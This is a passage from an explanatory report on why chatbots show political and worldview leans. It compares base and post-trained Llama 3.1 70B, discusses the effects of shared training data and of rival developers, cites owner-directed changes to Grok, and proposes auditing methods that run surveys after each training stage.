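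Auditors who ask every question in a new conversation could therefore miss how a chatbot answers after an hour with a user. The dialogues were between copies of a model and had no set task, so conversations with people about wages or religion might shift the answers less or in another direction. The longer survey also followed only one dialogue per model.

To look for a cause, Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base version described the world much as people do, while the post-trained version described it as less good, less safe and less alive. They suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous. If so, the lean would come from the aim of the training, even if no trainer had a gloomy view of the world. One pair of models is not enough to establish this, and the human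 scores came from mostly American volunteers.

### When rival developers' models lean alike

The error model's division of a lean into shared and individual parts helps test the pretraining explanation. Competing companies usually have different chief executives and different people writing their rules. If their chatbots lean the same way, one trainer's opinions can explain little of it, and something the companies have in common is a better candidate.

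Brookings found that most mainstream chatbots lean left, which fits this pattern. It attributes the lean partly to Reddit and Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. Truth Search also fits the pattern. It relied on another company's system and scored as liberal, even though its operator, a conservative network, gave it conservative sources.

Yet companies share more than text. Their employees and labelers may have similar educations and assumptions, and developers borrow one another's training methods. They also train models on text that other models have written, which can spread one company's choices to its rivals. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that, for reasons like these, the eight models they studied are not independent. Trainers' shared culture could therefore make models agree just as shared web text could. The changes in Qwen and Llama during post-training suggest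 that this stage contributes at least to models' judgments about countries and their general outlook.

We can learn more about individual trainers from the differences between rival chatbots. Arya's conservative answers and Grok's shift in July 2025 followed deliberate efforts to shape what the chatbots said, and by October 2026 Grok and GPT were recommending candidates from opposite parties. Training on Grokipedia also removed the left lean of a model described in an earlier section. An owner who reads his chatbot's answers and orders changes can shift those answers, even if the result is inconsistent. These cases are much weaker evidence about the influence of one labeler among forty, who controls neither the rules nor the choice of sources.

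Researchers still need a way to separate these causes. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) calls for methods that distinguish bias caused by a developer's safeguards from bias caused by its data. Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose surveying open models after each stage of post-training and recording the data used at that stage. An auditor could do the same with political questions and with facts that people often get wrong. To test the effect of a shared culture, a developer could train copies of one base model on ratings from labelers in countries that teach different versions of the same history.
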